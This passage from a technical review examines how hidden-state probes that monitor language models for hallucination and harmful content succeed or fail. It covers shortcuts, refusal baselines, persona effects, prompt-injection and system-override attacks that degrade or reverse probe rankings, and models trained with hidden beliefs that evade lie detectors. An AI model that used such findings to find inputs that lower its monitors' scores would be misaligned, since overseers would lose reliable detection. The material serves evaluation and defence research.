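On SQuAD, every detector did little or no better than guessing. Transfer from SQuAD to RAGTruth was also poor.

Even the RAGTruth results were less impressive than they look. The dataset mixes question answering, summarisation and data-to-text writing, in which a model turns structured data into prose, and models hallucinate far more often on data-to-text. The published figures fit a test set with 123 hallucinations in 150 data-to-text responses, 52 in 150 answers and 51 in 150 summaries. A rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else would catch 123 of the 226 hallucinated responses (54.4%) and wrongly flag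 27 of the 224 faithful ones (12.1%). The AUC of a yes-or-no rule is

(1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2

which here gives (1 + 0.544 − 0.121) / 2 = 0.712. Dubanowska and colleagues tried this rule and measured 0.7119, close to ReDeEP's score, although the rule ignores the response entirely.

A hidden-state probe can easily learn the same rule. The data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a structured data format, and a linear probe on Llama-2-7B's last layer recognised those prompts with an AUC of 1.0. This clue doesn't help within a single task, where the linear probe's AUC was only 0.64 to 0.69, compared with 0.80 for the three tasks together.

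SingProbe's AUC of 0.73 on RAGTruth with flash is barely above this rule's score. The two scores cover different sets of responses, so they don't show that SingProbe relies on the type of task. But no one can interpret its RAGTruth score without a breakdown by task.

Other researchers do find transfer, though it depends on the language model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated versions of the same statements. A probe that has only learned how correct sentences about cities usually sound should fail this test, because negation reverses the label but changes only a word or two. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B and on all six with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. The probes for Llama-3.1-8B also transferred to statements joined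 by "and" or "or", and Bao and colleagues report that they transferred to question answering.

As a control, Llama-3.1-8B's weights were replaced with random numbers and the probes were retrained. The AUC on held-out statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes depended on something the model had learned in training. They could still be relying on shortcuts, because a trained model also learns to represent topics, formats and styles.

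"Success" in these tests means any AUC above 0.5. By that standard, SAPLMA's 0.5520 on SQuAD would also count as successful transfer, although that score is too low for any operator to use. A builder should decide in advance what AUC on new data would be useful.

The choice of model explains some of the disagreement between the two studies, since Llama-2-7B produced the failures in the table and was the weakest model in the negation test. The tasks also differ, since Bao and colleagues used short statements of well-known facts, while RAGTruth tests whether a longer response is faithful to a source. Consistent with this, DRIFT transferred well between sets of factual questions, while CH-Wang and colleagues found poor transfer between grounded tasks.

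*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hidden states contain many truth directions, some of which work across most subjects and some in only one. In tests on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, linear probes transferred well between most domains but failed on sycophantic lies. If the hypothesis is right, probes on the same model can transfer well in some cases and badly in others. A probe learns whichever mixture of broad and narrow directions best fits its training data, so training on several kinds of hallucination should push it towards the broad ones. Checking whether this has worked requires a test on a source left out of training.

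### Matched controls

Testing a probe on an unseen dataset won't reveal a shortcut that also works on that dataset. To find such a shortcut, the builder needs harmless examples that match the harmful ones in everything except the harm.

In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) monitored agents, language models that use tools such as email or a web browser. Attackers can hide malicious instructions in documents or web pages that an agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. The researchers measured how the hidden state changed each time the agent received new content. They subtracted the average change for harmless content from the average change for harmful content to get a direction. The score is how far new content moves the hidden state along that direction.

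The direction passed a transfer test, detecting attacks in one style of wording with 96% accuracy after being fitted to attacks in another. The next tests were controls on Qwen3-8B.

| Content the agent reads | Average score | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary content | −14.5 | 0% |
| Long harmless story with no instruction | −7.3 | 0% |
| Harmless instruction in the attack's wording | 8.6 | 98% |
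| Malicious instruction in the attack's wording | 21.5 | 100% |

The long story rules out length as the explanation. The harmless instruction shows that, at the chosen threshold, the monitor detects inserted instructions, whether or not they are harmful. The transfer test couldn't reveal this because both styles of attack contained instructions.

The hidden states still carried a weaker signal of harm. Wang and colleagues kept the wording around the instruction fixed, varied only its goal, and tested on goals left out of the fitting. Malicious and harmless goals still separated with an average score of 0.97 across layers 20 to 32, where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.89 when the harmless goals also required actions with outside effects. The original training contrast had favoured the easier signal, but adding harmless instructions to the negative training examples would push a probe towards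 the harm signal.

The same study also shows why a builder should check when an alarm occurs. On ASEval, a benchmark that inserts attacks into otherwise ordinary sessions, a simpler version of the monitor flagged four of the 40 attacked sessions with Qwen3-32B. All four alarms came before the attack had started, in response to harmless text, but an evaluator who only counted flagged sessions would have recorded them as successes.

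To find out what determined the score, Wang and colleagues examined how harmless content moved the hidden states. With Qwen3-8B, the content's position in the session explained 57% of the variation along the average harmless direction, and its length explained almost none. Other large components separated tool output from user messages. Removing these directions raised the whole-session AUC from 0.712 to 0.958. A builder can run a similar analysis on a joint monitor by measuring how much of the variation in each score across harmless, correct responses comes from length, position, format and topic.

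Probes for harmful requests have the same weakness. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) cites Wang and others, who reported in 2025 that probes on the last token learned trigger words and collapsed on unfamiliar data. It also cites Schwarz, who found in 2026 that AUC dropped to 0.59–0.69 on pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topic.

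### Simple baselines and the model's own behaviour

Reading hidden states is worthwhile only if they add information beyond the text and the model's visible behaviour. Mishra and colleagues tested this for harmful requests with 15 language models. Their main test set contains 2,248 reworded requests, of which 1,712 are harmful and use slang, persuasive arguments or jailbreak tactics. The other 536 are harmless but use the same jailbreak tactics or contain one or two violent-sounding words.

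Hidden-state probes were compared with three kinds of text classifier. The simplest uses TF-IDF, which counts words and word pairs and gives less weight to common ones. Another uses sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that a small separate model computes to represent meaning. The last is the guard model Llama Guard 3.

The model's own refusals are another baseline. If a model refuses 4.5% of the harmless requests and 32% of the harmful ones, a monitor can be useful only if it catches more than 32% at the same false-positive rate. Mishra and colleagues therefore set each monitor's threshold to flag as many harmless requests as the model refused. The probes in the table read the last token of the request, and the figures are medians over the 15 models. All the trained classifiers used the same 2,000 examples per class.

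| Detector | AUC | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Small neural network probe | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| TF-IDF | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence embeddings, linear | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Sentence embeddings, small neural network | 0.811 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.811 | 39.5% |
| The model's own refusals | – | 32.1% |

Latent Guard, the prompt classifier that Zhao and colleagues built from the harmfulness signal, ranked requests less accurately than word counts did. The two trained probes did better, but only about as well as classifiers with no access to the language model. These weaknesses didn't show on familiar data, where the probes had AUCs of at least 0.998 and even TF-IDF reached 0.96 to 0.98.

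Reading the last formatting token before the reply gave better results. At that position, Latent Guard, trained on its original 200 examples, caught 43.9% of harmful requests. But Zhao and colleagues had found the refusal signal at the same position, so the score could simply reflect that the model is about to refuse.

To separate harm from refusal, Mishra and colleagues looked at requests that one model refused and another answered. For each pair of models, A and B, they calculated

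Π = AUC(A) + AUC(B) − 1

where AUC(A) measures how well A's score picks out the requests that A refused but B answered, and AUC(B) does the reverse. Suppose both scores depend only on the wording. If A's score picks out A's refusals with an AUC of 0.7, the same ranking gives B an AUC of 0.3, and Π is 0. If each score follows its own model's decisions, both AUCs can exceed 0.5. Values of 0.7 and 0.6, for example, give a Π of 0.3.

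In a separate set of 1,048 requests, Latent Guard's Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 at the last formatting token, so the better detector was also the one that followed the model's own decision. The same link appeared across all 38 probes compared on the reworded requests. Those with a Π of 0.18 or less caught at most 3 percentage points more than refusals did, while those with a Π of 0.25 or more caught 4 to 10 points more.

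Part of the gain may also come from undercounting refusals. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a list. An audit examined 135 replies to harmful requests that this rule had counted as answers. Only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the others were partial, sanitised or differently worded refusals. A better rule for recognising refusals would therefore have made the baseline harder to beat.

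The one exception came when the threshold was set using only the harmless requests with alarming words. Probes trained on 2,000 examples per class then caught 47 to 57 percentage points more harmful requests than refusals did. The corresponding sentence-embedding classifier gained only about 3 points, so the hidden states did contain extra information. But at that threshold, the false alarms shifted to harmless requests in jailbreak wording. The linear probe at the end of the request flagged 59% of these, while the model refused 4%.

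These results concern requests, so they apply most directly to SingProbe's query-intent scores. They also matter for the response-safety score at the start of an answer, when that score may still reflect the request. Once the model is writing harmful text, it has already failed to refuse, so a text classifier trained on the same responses is the more useful baseline. For the hallucination score, the baselines should include answer length, a probe given only the question, and the probabilities the model assigned to its own words.

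### Facts and roles

A probe trained on true and false statements may track what the persona the model has adopted would say instead of what is true. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. In that role, the models accepted as true 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed in 1500, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The truth probes' readings also moved towards "true". A hallucination monitor built on such a probe would become less likely to raise an alarm just as the model said more false things.

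Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the hidden states, which reduced the effect of the role by only 0% to 13%. A probe at the answer position had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with what the model said, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect, so the role changed the answers mostly through some other mechanism. A probe can predict an answer without detecting its cause, but if it detects only something correlated with the cause, that correlation can break down when conditions change.

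Ghosh is fairly confident that the effect occurs in at least four model families but less sure of the mechanism. The results cover only linear probes, so they don't show that SingProbe, which uses an attention block and different labels, has the same weakness.

A careful version of the test needs two kinds of false statement. *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studies the same question with linear truth probes. A forum post on the study, *When role playing do models believe what they say*, describes comparing falsehoods the historical figure would have believed with falsehoods on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. For example, Aristotle would have agreed that the Sun orbits the Earth, but not that the Sun orbits the Moon. The probe's score should change for both statements if old-fashioned language is causing the change,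 but mainly for the first if the role is causing it.

The model must also know the correct answer, since otherwise a low score could reflect ignorance. To check this, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) samples five answers to each question from the model as an ordinary assistant and keeps only the questions the assistant consistently answers correctly. A builder could ask the remaining questions again under several roles and compare the hallucination scores.

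The builder also has to decide how the monitor should treat false statements made in a role. A user who asks for a scene in which a medieval astronomer explains the heavens wants false statements, but the same statements may mislead a student if a teaching assistant adopts the role to make a lesson livelier. A monitor that scores truth should flag both cases, and the application can then ignore the alarm in fiction.

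A model may also represent other properties differently when it plays a role. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* derives directions for traits such as assertiveness under different roles and finds that each trait's direction changes with the role. The paper therefore warns that probes fitted to the default assistant may get worse as the model moves away from that role. The safety score needs a role-play test for the same reason.

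Training can change a model more deeply than a prompt can. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute tested four lie detectors on 31 models prompted to lie, and the detectors worked better on the more capable models. They also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what the models said. On these, every detector based on hidden states or word probabilities did sharply worse. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still worked well, with an average accuracy of 82% over lies and honest answers, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs.

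Lies and hallucinations are different faults, since a liar knows the statement is false and a model that invents a date may not. But the result is a reason to repeat the checks after any fine-tuning, even if the builder also retrains the probe.

### Changed conditions

A probe trained on ordinary use may fail when someone attacks the system, even if the probe is only meant to find mistakes. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) used only ordinary sessions to train linear probes to predict whether an agent's next tool call would be wrong. They tested the probes on new tasks, both in ordinary sessions and under prompt injection, system override and tool poisoning attacks.

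For comparison, they calculated the average entropy of the tokens in each tool call, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. This measure needs no training. The table gives AUCs for detecting wrong tool calls.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B, probe | Qwen2.5-7B, entropy | Qwen2.5-14B, probe | Qwen2.5-14B, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.695 | 0.736 |
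| Prompt injection | 0.642 | 0.819 | 0.702 | 0.763 |
| System override | 0.575 | 0.782 | 0.431 | 0.758 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.642 | 0.799 | 0.731 | 0.759 |

With the 14-billion-parameter model, system override pushed the probe below 0.5, so correct calls tended to score as riskier than wrong ones. Adjusting the threshold cannot fix a reversed ranking. Entropy hardly changed. Prompt injection and tool poisoning did little damage to the probe, so an average over the four conditions would partly hide the failure under system override.

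Only the system-override differences on the 14-billion-parameter model were statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The probes read only the last layer, at the last token before the tool call, and shared 1,027 training records among three models. Probes that used a middle layer and more data might have done better. The comparison also favored entropy, which covers the call itself, whereas the probe had to predict the error beforehand.

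Bhandari and Lingthep don't know why the ranking reversed. The reversal is a reason to test both the hallucination score and the safety score of a joint monitor on attacked sessions, and to keep an uncertainty measure that takes little compute alongside the hallucination score. An attacker who knows about the monitor may also look for inputs that lower its scores, so good results on existing attacks don't guarantee resistance to new ones.

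### The four-cell test

Evaluators should also check whether a joint monitor's two scores rely on the same feature instead of detecting separate risks. False text can be harmless and harmful text can be accurate, so evaluators can test all four combinations of truth and harm and report how often each score flags text that has only the other risk. The *SingProbe Technical Report* doesn't report these rates. Its safety benchmarks don't label whether responses are true, and its hallucination benchmarks don't label whether they are harmful.

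The responses should come in sets of four on the same topic, with similar length and format. For a set about door locks, the four responses could be:

- an accurate explanation of how to replace your own lock
- the same explanation with a mistake in one step
- accurate instructions for breaking into someone else's home
- the same instructions with a mistake in one step

If every test example is a set of instructions, a score can't separate harmful text from harmless text by format. The safety policy has to specify whether instructions for a crime still count as harmful if they contain a mistake. Topics where the falsehood causes the harm, such as wrong medical doses, belong in a separate test because truth and harm can't vary independently in those topics.

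The evaluator should also sort some of the monitored model's own responses into the same four cells, so that the test doesn't rely only on edited mistakes. Different people should label truth and harm, without seeing each other's labels. The evaluator should apply the thresholds the operator plans to use, chosen on other data.

With 400 responses per cell, an alarm rate of 5% has a 95% margin of error of about 2 percentage points, and a rate of 40% has a margin of about 5. If accurate harmless responses trigger the hallucination alarm 5% of the time and accurate harmful ones trigger it 10% of the time, there is roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting the difference. The 1,600 responses need 3,200 labels, which takes about 107 hours at two minutes per label, or twice as long if two people check every label.

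A cell of 40 responses would take much less work, but Wang and colleagues put the margin of error for a group that size at about 13 percentage points, so a pilot of that size could reveal only a large problem. Even if the monitor raised no safety alarms on 400 harmless responses, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.75%.

The following table shows an invented result for a monitor with a shared shortcut. None of these figures comes from a real system.

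| Response (400 of each) | Hallucination alarms | Safety alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True and harmless | 20 (5%) | 2 (0.5%) |
| False and harmless | 160 (40%) | 6 (1.5%) |
| True and harmful | 128 (32%) | 336 (84%) |
| False and harmful | 152 (38%) | 340 (85%) |

This monitor would look sound in ordinary tests. On harmless text, the hallucination score catches 40% of false responses at a false-positive rate of 5%. The safety score catches about 85% of harmful responses and rarely fires on harmless ones.

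However, the hallucination score also flags 32% of accurate harmful responses, more than six times its rate on accurate harmless ones. It flags 38% of inaccurate harmful responses, but with 400 responses in each group, chance could explain the difference between 32% and 38%. On this kind of text, the hallucination score is therefore mostly a second harm detector.

The safety score doesn't have a comparable problem, because falsehood raises its alarm rate on harmless text by only one percentage point. But a strict threshold can hide a shared signal that pushes few scores past it. The evaluator should also calculate two AUCs, which don't depend on the thresholds. The first is the chance that the hallucination score is higher for an accurate harmful response than for an accurate harmless one. The second is the chance that the safety score is higher for a false harmless response than for a true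 harmless one. Both should be close to 0.5. With 400 responses in each cell, the margin of error is about 0.04, but the evaluator should calculate it by resampling whole sets of four, because responses on the same topic are similar.

To check whether sharing the probe causes alarms on the wrong risk, the evaluator can run the same 1,600 responses through a hallucination-only version. If that version fires on 7% of the accurate harmful responses, joint training is the likely cause, and using separate probes should help. If it fires on about 32%, like the shared probe, the fault probably lies in the hallucination data or the hidden states, and a separate probe would have the same problem.

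Refusals need a separate version of the test because both of SingProbe's training tasks label them as negative. The evaluator can add a sentence such as "I can't help with that, but here is some general information" to the start of every response, then compare the scores of the text that follows with and without it. If the hallucination and safety scores both fall on responses that are still false or harmful, the monitor has learned to give lower scores to text that follows refusal wording.
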